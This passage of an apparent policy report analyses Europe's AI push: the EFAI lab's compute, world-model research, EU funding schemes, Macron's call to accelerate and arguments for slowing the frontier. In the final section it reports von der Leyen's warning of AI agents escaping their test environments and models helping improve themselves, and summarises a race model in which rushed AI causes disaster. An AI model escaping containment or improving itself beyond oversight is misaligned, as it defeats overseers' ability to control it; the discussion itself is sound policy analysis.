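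Colossus, the data centre in Memphis where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models, already had about 200,000 GPUs in 2025, more than 17 times EFAI's 11,400. It could use up EFAI's allowance for a year in three weeks, and newer American sites are larger still. The EU also plans much larger sites. When the Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025, it expected each to have around 100,000 chips, about four times as many as the smaller "AI factories" it was then setting up, according to EOC's repost of the announcement, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*. EFAI's share would therefore be less than half of one AI factory. It can't count on a gigafactory at the start, since the EU opened the bidding for them only in July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

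For a research laboratory, though, this is a lot of computing time. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, so a year's allowance would cover three such runs. It would also be enough for 35 runs like the final training run of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, which DeepSeek reported took 2.8 million GPU-hours. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but no European university could train the largest Llama 3.1 model even once.

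EFAI would also use a large share of the computing time that Europe's public computers can supply. JUPITER, the German machine that became Europe's fastest supercomputer in 2025, has about 24,000 GPUs and can deliver about 210 million GPU-hours a year. EFAI would use nearly half of that. Climate scientists and biologists already compete for time on these machines, so the countries will have to turn some of them away or pay for new machines.

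The hours may also come from several computers in different countries, and the distance between them would slow the exchange of results between GPUs during training. If each of the seven countries supplied an equal share, each site would have about 1,600 processors. That would suit many medium-sized experiments but would be too few for one large training run.

### The bet on world models

The Élysée describes EFAI's research under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". Le Fil IA gives models of the physical world as an example of the new designs the laboratory should study. That site is a weak source, because AI agents write its articles and no person checked this one before publication. Still, the example fits the heading, and such world models are the best-known alternative to larger language models.

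A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text that begins "The glass fell off the table and", it gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the one that really followed. A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, usually from video or sensor data, and often takes into account what somebody does there. In symbols, the two estimate:

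- Language model: P(next token | previous tokens)
- World model: P(next state | current state, action)

The action makes a world model useful for robots because a robot can try out many movements inside the model, compare the predicted results and carry out only the best one. Mistral's crash model is distantly related and very narrow.

The simplest way to build a world model is to predict every pixel of the next video frame, but much of the effort goes into details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, favours a different method. One part of the model, the encoder, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another part predicts the summary of a missing piece from the summaries of the rest, and training reduces the gap between the prediction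 and the real summary. An encoder could eliminate this gap by giving every video the same summary, but the model would then be useless, so developers have to build in safeguards.

Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. To move a robot arm, the program received a picture of the goal, generated many possible movements and predicted the result of each. It kept those that came closest to the picture and repeated the search before it moved the arm. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. A robot model that had learned by imitating demonstrations managed 15% and 10%. The researchers ran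 few trials, and the program needed 16 seconds to calculate each movement, which is too slow for a factory. In March 2026 a new version raised the success rate for grasping objects by 20 percentage points.

Other tests are less encouraging. Another Meta team published IntPhys 2, a set of videos in which some events are physically impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. People spot nearly all of these events, but the AI models tested did little better than guessing. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they adapted it to calculate the force of gravity, its answers implied nonsensical laws that varied between sets of planets. Their model was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, so supporters of new designs can cite the result too. But V-JEPA 2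 also learns by prediction, and good predictions alone don't show that it has learned the underlying physics.

Language models have improved faster than many of their critics expected, and developers now train them on images and video as well as text. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent that can reliably reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An agent built on a language model may therefore already contain some form of world model, so a purpose-built one has to be better or cheaper to be worth building. Results from V-JEPA 2 suggest that it could be for robots, but there is little sign of that so far for programming or office work.

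The bet suits EFAI's computing resources. V-JEPA 2 has about a billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than the largest language models, so 11,400 processors could run many experiments of that size. If a new design works, however, it will probably need far larger training runs to become a product, and open publication would let the companies that own the largest clusters use it first. OpenAI, for example, built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

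Moreover, private investors probably will pay for such research. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to develop world models. That is more than EFAI's private partners have promised to contribute over five years. EFAI can still be worthwhile if it pursues ideas with no foreseeable product and publishes its failures, which a start-up has little reason to do.

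### How EFAI differs from a "CERN for AI"

Twelve European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. Researchers have wanted something similar for AI since at least 2017. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, proposed bringing leading researchers together, with first-rate resources and freedom, to build trustworthy AI.

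Politicians have used the label loosely. In February 2025 von der Leyen called the partnership behind the gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris Action Summit*. But a gigafactory would serve many customers and have no research programme of its own. The EU also runs RAISE, a virtual institute for the use of AI in science. It is a distributed network with 107 million euros in funding, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge support to RAISE in October.

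EFAI is closer to the original idea because it would employ its own researchers, but it is much smaller. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations estimated that a CERN for AI would cost roughly 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years. EFAI would have about 2 billion over five years, even counting its computing time at market prices. EFAI also depends on five-year pledges from companies, whereas CERN's 20-odd member states pay under a treaty, in proportion to their national income.

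The think tank also wanted a laboratory that could do sensitive research behind strong security, partly to protect it from espionage, whereas EFAI's founders chose open science. Openness should make hiring easier and lets outsiders check the results. It also means Europe's advantage would have to come from the researchers and start-ups that stay there.

EFAI is probably the successor to the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The same three are behind both projects, which are both public-private non-profits. If so, the laboratory will open more than a year late. CFG warned that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, a budget that covered one frontier model in the first year would cover less than 1% of one in the fifth. This may be why the founders replaced "Frontier"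 with "Future" in the name and turned to new designs.

In mid-November, two weeks before the summit, 54 researchers and entrepreneurs, including LeCun, called for a radical increase in AI investment in the next EU budget, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026). Because their letter came before the launch, it was not a judgment on EFAI. Interia Biznes' *Liderzy nauki, biznesu i technologii biją na alarm ws. AI* reports that Sankowski, who advises EFAI, joined the appeal, so he presumably sees the laboratory as a start that needs much more money.

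## What public money stands behind the push?

Three large European schemes could help pay for the companies' projects: the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF), the AI gigafactories, and an AI project under rules that let several governments subsidise companies together. Their headline amounts add up to about 90 billion euros, compared with the 800 million that private partners have promised EFAI. But most of the 90 billion is private money that the public share is supposed to attract. EU officials usually promise to "mobilise" a sum, which includes everything that other investors put into the same projects.

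### The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

The European Commission proposed the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) on 25 November 2026, a week before the summit, alongside the draft Quantum Act. The fund would buy shares in European companies in AI, quantum computing, chips and other fields the Commission considers critical. It is meant to make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than existing EU schemes, according to *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026).

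The 50 billion euros is only an aim, which Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called a "target scale". The Commission's official announcement, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, gives no amount, and Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026) reported that the Commission had not officially settled on one. The figure combines public and private capital, according to Blick's *L'UE veut un fonds souverain de 50 milliards pour l'IA* (2026).

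The Commission hopes for six private euros for every public one, according to *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026). That would make the public share one seventh of the total, or about 7 billion euros, which the EU, its member states and the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's own lender, would have to provide between them. The Commission estimates that the wider push for technological sovereignty would require about 500 billion euros, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), an article on the investment news site HedgeCo.

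A grant pays for a particular piece of work and leaves the company's ownership unchanged. An equity investor owns part of the company and shares in its gains and losses, as GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) explained. Kitson's *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (2026) reported that the Commission wants to use equity stakes to keep companies in Europe.

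Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital, so a company that needs several hundred million euros often turns to American or Asian investors, who may want it to move its headquarters or list its shares in New York. Existing EU schemes invest at most 30 million or 300 million euros at a time, depending on the scheme, and STEF is meant for larger amounts.

STEF could also use its votes. In many European countries, a company needs two thirds or three quarters of shareholders' votes to merge or to move its legal seat abroad, so a large minority shareholder can block either. But such a stake in a successful company is expensive. A third of Mistral, for example, would cost at least 7 billion euros at its September valuation of more than 21 billion, as much as STEF's entire public share. A smaller investor can negotiate a veto in its contract, but the founders will want something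 in return, such as a higher price. STEF's private investors may also prefer to sell to the highest bidder, wherever it is based.

Mistral is the only obvious candidate for STEF among the eight companies. The others can already raise money by selling shares or bonds. If BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML set up a separate company for their chip design centres, it might also qualify.

STEF needs two kinds of approval. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must adopt the Quantum Act. The fund's size also depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which needs the consent of Parliament and the agreement of all 27 governments. On the night after Virkkunen presented STEF, the governments failed to agree on that budget, and António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, cancelled the second day of talks.

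Some of STEF's public money would probably come from the European Competitiveness Fund. The Commission has proposed 234.3 billion euros for it, and Parliament's industry committee wants 264.35 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). STEF's entire public share would take only about 3% of the Commission's figure. The bigger obstacle is the dispute over the whole EU budget. If the governments still disagree at the end of 2027, the EU treaties extend the old spending limits, which would leave no obvious room for a new fund.

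The Commission wants STEF to start by 2028, and it is unlikely to start earlier on any scale because the new budget begins that January. STEF will come too late for the data centres that Mistral plans to open by the end of 2027.

### Smaller funds that already invest

The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led Mistral's funding round in September, shows how STEF might work. On 4 August, the Commission completed the legal steps to set up the fund, which has a target of 5 billion euros (European Commission's *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026)). The Commission has committed 1 billion of this and will invest on the same terms as the other investors, according to the European Innovation Council, the EU body that funds young technology companies. The EU's money comes from its research programme, Horizon Europe, and the private equity firm EQT chooses the investments (era.gv.at's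 *Legal steps completed to set up Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026)). Stanciuc reported that the fund began investing this autumn, starting with the Finnish satellite company ICEYE.

Mistral, one of the eight companies, has therefore already received some EU money, though probably not much. If the fund put in its usual maximum of 300 million euros, and a fifth of that came from the Commission, the EU's share would be 60 million euros, or 2% of the funding round.

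Part of the other 4 billion euros in the Scaleup Europe Fund's target is public money. The founding investors that the Commission announced in 2025 included EIFO, which the Danish state owns.

The European Innovation Council also runs a smaller scheme, which invests 10 to 30 million euros in companies that are raising 50 to 150 million or more. In November 2025 it proposed a combined 171 million euros for one group of companies, subject to further checks (European Innovation Council's *New scale up investments under the EIC STEP Scale Up scheme* (2025)).

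Both schemes aim to raise about four euros from other sources for every euro from the EU, compared with six for STEF. At four to one, STEF's 7 billion euros of public money would grow to about 36 billion euros in total instead of 50 billion.

An older scheme, the European Tech Champions Initiative, relies entirely on public money. The EIB and five countries, including France and Germany, put 3.75 billion euros into it in 2023. It invests in private venture funds, which choose the companies, so it is a poor tool for a government that wants to support a particular project.

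### The AI gigafactories

The gigafactories are closest to Mistral and ASML's computing project. They come from InvestAI, a plan that von der Leyen presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It was to mobilise 200 billion euros, of which companies and investors had pledged 150 billion. The EU was to raise the other 50 billion, including a 20-billion-euro fund for gigafactories. The Commission planned to take the first public money from existing EU programmes, so some of it would have been redirected from other uses.

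Interest in the gigafactories was high at first, and by June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 countries. Early candidates included a group around the telecoms company Telefónica, which proposed a site in Catalonia, and a joint bid by Poland and the Baltic states. An expression of interest costs little and is not binding, so these numbers are better evidence of the appeal of subsidies than of how many sites investors would pay for. Nokia's alliance with Telia is the clearest link between the gigafactories and the eight companies.

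The Commission had planned the formal call for bids for the last quarter of 2025, but the EU first had to change the rules of EuroHPC, the partnership through which it and its member states buy supercomputers. Bidding for seven gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026, and the Commission wants them to start operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). That would be more than three years after von der Leyen's announcement.

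The Spanish edition of Euronews put the investment at 30 billion euros, or about 4.3 billion per site. At Arthur Mensch's price for data centres, 4.3 billion would buy roughly 90 megawatts, enough for 30,000 to 45,000 advanced GPUs. The Commission originally had around 100,000 chips per site in mind. The sites may start small and grow, but at current prices 30 billion euros doesn't pay for seven gigafactories of the size von der Leyen announced.

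Most of this money would have to be private. Under the EuroHPC rules, the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the host countries must contribute at least as much. If the whole 30 billion went on equipment, and the EU paid the full 17% and the host countries only matched it, the EU and the host countries would each pay about 5 billion and private investors about 20 billion.

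Those investors need customers, because chips are out of date within a few years and a gigafactory that leaves them idle loses money quickly. Governments could reduce this risk by ordering compute in advance, much as ASML and four other customers have done with Mistral. A company that builds its own data centre with such orders, as Mistral is doing, may also decide that it can do without the subsidy and its conditions.

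### The AI project under the IPCEI rules

EU law normally bars governments from giving companies subsidies that distort competition. One exception is an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), in which several countries subsidise a joint project with the Commission's approval. The money comes mainly from national budgets. In September 2026 the German technology news site Heise reported that an IPCEI for AI involved 19 countries and more than 10 billion euros.

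The Commission limits the subsidy to what it calls the funding gap, the loss a company would expect to make on its project without the subsidy. Suppose a chip design centre costs 400 million euros and its owners expect it to earn 300 million, both in today's money. Governments can pay up to 100 million. The rule gives companies a reason to forecast low earnings, so the Commission can require them to pay back part of a large subsidy if the project earns more than forecast.

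This scheme suits the chip design centres best. It is open to large companies and normally requires at least four countries to take part. The four partners have headquarters or major sites in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Spain. The companies would have to develop something that goes beyond existing technology and share some of what they learn, which may be awkward for a carmaker that wants its own chip.

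Earlier projects suggest how public and private money might be divided. In 2023 the Commission approved up to 1.2 billion euros in subsidies for a cloud computing project in which SAP and Siemens took part, and expected 1.4 billion in private investment. For a chip project, the figures were 8.1 billion and 13.7 billion. If the 10 billion for AI includes public and private money in similar proportions, the public share would be around 4 billion.

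The cloud project took about three years from the first political declaration to approval. Each government mostly pays for the companies on its own territory, which gives richer countries an advantage. So a few of the nineteen countries in the AI project may provide most of the money.

### How much is already committed

The table gives amounts in billions of euros. The public shares of the gigafactories and the AI IPCEI are estimates based on the rules and the earlier projects.

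| Scheme | Headline amount | Public share | Status | First spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEF | 50 | About 7, hoped for | Proposed, no budget | 2028 at the earliest |
| AI gigafactories | 30 | About 10 | Bidding opened in July 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| AI IPCEI | Over 10 | About 4 | In preparation | Probably 2027 or later |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | 5 | At least 1 | Investing | Autumn 2026 |
| European Tech Champions Initiative | 3.75 | 3.75 | Investing | 2023 |

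The headline amounts total almost 99 billion euros. Committed public money totals 4.75 billion, of which 3.75 billion dates from 2023. The only firm new commitment is the Commission's 1 billion for the Scaleup Europe Fund. The EU has presumably also set aside money for the gigafactories, since it has opened the bidding, but it has not announced a contract with any builder.

This count leaves out TechEU, through which the EIB aims to mobilise 70 billion euros for European technology by 2027. Much of that money is loans, and it covers many industries besides AI.

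### Whether private money will follow

Gupta argues that the EU meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market for it, and misses them when it depends on private investors. EuroHPC's supercomputers are the best example of success, since the EU and its member states paid for them and they were built. On this view, STEF is likely to be smaller and later than announced.

The record is more mixed than Gupta's list of failures suggests. In 2018 the Commission set a target of 20 billion euros in total public and private AI investment for 2018 to 2020, and 20 billion a year after that. Its monitoring service estimated that investment in 2019 was 7.9 to 9 billion. Gupta presents this as 40 to 45% of the annual target, but that target applied only after 2020. Investment in 2019 was above the average of about 6.7 billion a year needed to meet the 2018 to 2020 target.

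The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, still found in 2024 that the EU had "so far had little success" in building up its AI industry, and that the gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States had more than doubled from 2018 to 2020. Europe could be on course for its own target while falling further behind, because American investors were spending much more.

The Chips Act is a stronger case. In 2025 the auditors called its target of a 20% market share "very unlikely", since the Commission's own forecast showed Europe's share rising by only about two percentage points between 2022 and 2030. The Commission directly managed only about 4.5 billion of the 86 billion euros the act was meant to mobilise, so it had little control over the rest. Three months after the audit, Intel, whose business was in trouble, gave up its plan for a factory in Magdeburg, even though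 Germany had promised almost 9.9 billion euros for it.

The Commission replies that the Chips Act has brought in 80 billion euros of investment. If that is right, 93% of the money came and Europe's market share still barely rose, which points to an unrealistic target more than to reluctant investors. But the figure may include announced projects that companies could still cancel, which was the status of Intel's factory for more than two years.

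In 2015 the Commission and the EIB set up the European Fund for Strategic Investments, the EU's largest experiment of this kind, which used a public guarantee to encourage investment. In 2020 the Commission announced that the fund had met its target by mobilising more than 500 billion euros. But the auditors had found in 2019 that the reported totals overstated the fund's effect, partly because some projects could have found money elsewhere.

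Europe's battery production capacity has grown two hundredfold, but mostly through Asian manufacturers, according to Gupta. Private investment brought factories and jobs, but Europe still depends on foreign companies for much of the technology. STEF would avoid this by investing only in European companies, though that leaves it fewer to choose from.

The Commission has a reasonable answer to the general objection. The EU budget is only about 1% of the EU's economic output, so it can't pay for data centres and chip companies on its own. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* quotes a Commission official who told reporters that public funding should serve "as a catalyst to crowd in private capital". Private investors also have a strong reason to reject bad projects because they risk their own money, a reason that officials under political pressure may lack.

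This is harder to reconcile with STEF's purpose of making riskier investments. On equal terms, private investors will join only if they expect a good return, and then the company might have found the money anyway. To draw them into a riskier project, the public side has to offer better terms, for example by taking the first losses. But the more private money STEF tries to attract with each public euro, the less protection it can offer private investors. With one public euro for every six private ones, they are protected until the fund has lost a seventh of its value, about 14%, and the public money has run out. At the four-to-one ratio of the smaller schemes, the protection would last until losses reached 20%.

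## Is Macron right that Europe must speed up to win?

Emmanuel Macron closed the summit on 2 December by saying that there was "no other choice for Europeans" but to accelerate, and that "we can win this race and we want to win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News). The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since a company that has to work faster because it is losing customers may still go under.

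Macron gave his reasons the next day at Adopt AI, in a speech that 凤凰网 reported. He argued that AI will shape Europe's future, and that Europeans who only buy it from American or Chinese companies let others decide that future. To have a say, he said, they must innovate, start companies and use European AI on European platforms. He was also sure that those who adopt AI quickly will do well. The summit's joint text adds a warning that AI will upend manufacturing, robotics, life sciences, aerospace and defence, and that Europe's position in these industries is at risk.

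Macron did not say in any of these reported remarks what Europe would have to achieve to win. Much of the argument about the pledge depends on what would count as winning.

### What Macron asked for

Macron made his most concrete request two and a half weeks before the summit. As Njeh (2026) reported in *Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*, he wants Europe to add 1 gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028, at a cost of about 50 billion euros over five years. He also wants a common European strategy for building data centres, with part of the capacity reserved for European companies.

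The price is close to Arthur Mensch's estimate for a gigawatt, but the timetable is much faster than that of Mistral, which expects to have up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. If Mistral had to supply the full gigawatt, it would need to expand its present 84 megawatts twelvefold in about two years.

Macron wants governments to decide faster. After EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, he wrote that European AI companies should find computing power, capital and customers within Europe, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). His complaint about slowness is fair. The Dublin meeting was the leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT, and it left the questions about investment open, as Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026) concluded in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI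 challenges*. The large companies at the Paris summit had the same complaint and asked for faster procedures and more money for infrastructure, González reported.

At Adopt AI, Macron called for more private and public investment (Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026)). He also told companies to keep hiring young people as they adopt AI. He said refusing to hire juniors because a language model can do their work is "a stupidity", because a law firm or bank will need those juniors as partners in ten years. He said AI should take the drudgery out of their first years so that they learn faster. *Macron says refusing to hire young people because of AI is 'stupidity'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he compared this to factories adopting robots 30 years ago. He said the factories that brought in robots saved jobs and retrained their workers, while those that refused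 them had to close.

Research on robots supports Macron's argument for individual companies. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Companies that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people, while companies that didn't adopt them lost jobs. But the adopters grew partly by taking business from competitors. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found the same growth among adopters in French manufacturing, but total employment in an industry fell by about 3.2% for every 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption.

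So a company can be right to hurry even if its industry ends up with fewer jobs. Whether Europe gains depends largely on where the losing competitors are. Europe gains if BMW takes sales from a Chinese carmaker, but if BMW takes them from Renault, Renault's loss offsets most of the gain.

### How far behind Europe is

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put private investment in AI in 2025 at about 286 billion dollars in the United States and 12 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's spending. The previous edition put private investment in 2024 at about 109 billion dollars in the United States, 19 billion in Europe and 9 billion in China. Europe therefore had roughly twice China's private investment that year, but the same edition listed 15 notable new models from China and only three from Europe. State money and the internal budgets of China's large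 technology companies explain some of this difference, but a lack of private capital can't be Europe's only problem.

The gap in data centres is wider. Early in 2026, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast combined capital spending of roughly 500 billion dollars for the year, most of it for data centres and the equipment inside. At that rate they would spend the equivalent of Macron's 50 billion euros in about six weeks. Chinese companies spend far less. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, planned to spend around 23 billion dollars in 2026, the Financial Times reported. Macron's plan comes to 10 billion euros a year, about half of ByteDance's budget. His gigawatt is slightly less than the planned capacity of a single OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas.

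The United States had about 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to data the research group Epoch AI collected in 2025. These shares are rough, because the data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and some owners keep their clusters secret. But even a large error would leave Europe a distant third.

If American computing capacity doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold in four years. Europe now has a fifteenth of America's capacity, so it would need 240 times its present capacity to catch up in that time. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims only to triple computing capacity in the EU, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). If the rest of the world also tripled its capacity over the same period, Europe's share of world capacity would remain 5%.

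Mistral's models are also behind. When Mistral Large 3 came out on 2 December 2025, exactly a year before the summit, it ranked second on a popular leaderboard, but only among open models that answer without first reasoning step by step. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese company, led among models whose weights anyone can download. Macron seems to know that Mistral is behind, since he said in November that the new capacity would let it stay in the competition or "even go further".

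China's record gives him some support, though. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models with about a fifth of the American computing power. They had good engineers and could learn from what the leaders had already published or sold. A European developer could do the same. Matching China's computing power would mean tripling Europe's share of the world total, which is hard but not absurd. That would keep Europe near the front, though not in the lead.

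Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, estimated in a 2024 report that the EU needs an extra 750 to 800 billion euros of investment a year, or 4.4 to 4.7% of its GDP. A year later he raised the figure to almost 1.2 trillion euros, largely because of defence. Only about 150 billion of the original estimate was for digital technology, including broadband networks, and more than half was for energy and transport, though people often quote Draghi's totals in debates about AI. Ursula von der Leyen's figure of at least 500 billion euros for technological sovereignty is a total for a broad programme, so it can't be compared directly with Draghi's yearly amounts.

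### Benefiting from models that others build

Von der Leyen disagreed with the idea of a race to the frontier before Macron's summit speech. In her yearly State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, the Commission president said that Europeans need not be "the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. She wanted Europe to excel at using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence, and Soares and Jahangir saw her new position as a major shift. She gave the address two weeks after the Government of the Netherlands published the Franco-Dutch call for European action on developing frontier models.

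Good economic evidence supports her view. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to users through lower prices and better products. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have pulled ahead of their rivals by spreading general-purpose technologies widely. Before the First World War, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States grew faster because it trained many ordinary engineers and put machine tools into all kinds of factories.

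Europe has plenty of room to do this. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. Companies in both countries could buy the same American models, and neither country has a frontier developer of its own, so the lack of one doesn't explain Romania's low share. Skills, management and data quality are more likely causes, and they are cheaper to fix than a shortage of data centres.

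The eight companies' projects fit her argument quite well. BMW's crash model, for example, depends on the company's archive of simulations, which no American laboratory has, and it doesn't need general abilities such as writing or mathematics.

But Nordhaus's result depends on competition. Users gain most when several suppliers sell similar products and prices fall, and less if two or three companies control the best models or a government decides who may buy them. Davies (2026) wrote that the American suspension of access to Anthropic's models in June reminded Europe "that rules can change overnight". Developers might also keep their strongest models for their own use, such as designing drugs or chips, and sell those products instead of the model. A country that had planned to rely on other people's models would then have to compete with the models' owners.

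Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, made a subtler objection to Soares and Jahangir. She argued that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its lead in applications, even though it doesn't need to win the race for scale. People who have never trained a large model are worse at adapting one and at judging whether a supplier's claims are true. This seems right, and it is a better argument for something like the European Future AI Initiative than for a 50-billion-euro building programme.

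Macron and von der Leyen disagree less than their slogans suggest. Macron also thinks that fast adopters will prosper, and von der Leyen's Commission helped to found the new laboratory. They differ mainly over whether Europeans should adopt *European* AI. Macron wants companies to move quickly and to buy European, and these aims conflict whenever the European product is worse. A German car-parts supplier that waits two years for a good European model gives a competitor in Ohio a two-year head start. The conflict is severe for general office work and programming but mild for industrial AI, because European suppliers are strong there.

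### Whether this is a bad time to spend

Between Macron's announcement of the target and the summit, it became harder to persuade investors that Europe should hurry. Shares in AI companies had already fallen sharply. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, lost 5.5% on 5 November and stood about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Later that month, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026).

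Financing is circular when a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Both companies then look healthier than they are, and trouble at one quickly spreads to the other. ASML already owns shares in Mistral, and its order from the company is a small European example.

European companies have overpaid in a technology race before. In 2000, telecoms companies that feared missing the mobile internet paid the German government €50.8 billion and the British government £22.5 billion for 3G licences. Their share prices collapsed soon afterwards. A venture of Spain's Telefónica and Finland's Sonera, which had paid about €8.4 billion for its German licence, gave up in 2002 without building a 3G network. The mobile internet became as important as its promoters had said, but that didn't help the companies that had bought licences too early and at too high a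 price.

Another reason to wait is that computing power is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 30% more computing power each year. At that rate, a billion euros would buy almost 70% more in two years than it does today. If the American boom ends badly, the prices of chips and even whole data centres could fall much further.

But a buyer who always waits for next year's chips never owns any, and during two years without computing power, researchers leave and customers sign long contracts with other suppliers. Falling share prices are also weak evidence about whether AI is useful, because they reflect that investors had expected even more profit from it.

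Macron's 10 billion euros a year is about 0.05% of the EU's GDP. Losing all of it would ruin some investors and probably Mistral, but it wouldn't cause a European financial crisis. American companies have far more to lose from overbuilding. An American crash would hurt Europe whether or not it had built anything, since ASML's sales depend on plans for chip factories.

Europe should probably move faster on some parts of a data centre than on others. Chips account for most of the cost and age quickly. Land, permits, buildings and grid connections cost less, last for decades and can take years to arrange. Europe could speed these up and buy the chips in stages, as customers appear. The procedures that the companies complain about mostly concern the parts that take years to arrange, so this would meet one of their main demands without committing 50 billion euros on the basis of the market in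 2026.

### Slowing the frontier down

Some people object to the race itself. In the same September speech, von der Leyen said that Europe should "pace the frontier". She warned of AI agents that had escaped their test environments and of models that help improve themselves. She told Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies were saying it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She planned to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks.

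The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for a slowdown that month. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

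*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can make everyone less careful. In its model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.5, both know this, and both would rather risk a disaster than lose. The rival takes no precautions and scores 0.5. The leader can still win with a safety level of just under 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If a third team joins with a capability of 0.8, the leader has to cut its safety level to just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the third team's capability is only 0.3, the leader's safety level and the chance of disaster stay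 the same.

Real laboratories aren't that reckless, and unlike the teams in the model, they can talk to each other. But the example is still awkward for Macron, because it implies that Europe's efforts add more danger as they succeed. While Europe is far behind, the leaders can ignore it, so its efforts add little. Someone who takes the risk seriously should worry about a European frontier developer roughly in proportion to its chances of catching up.

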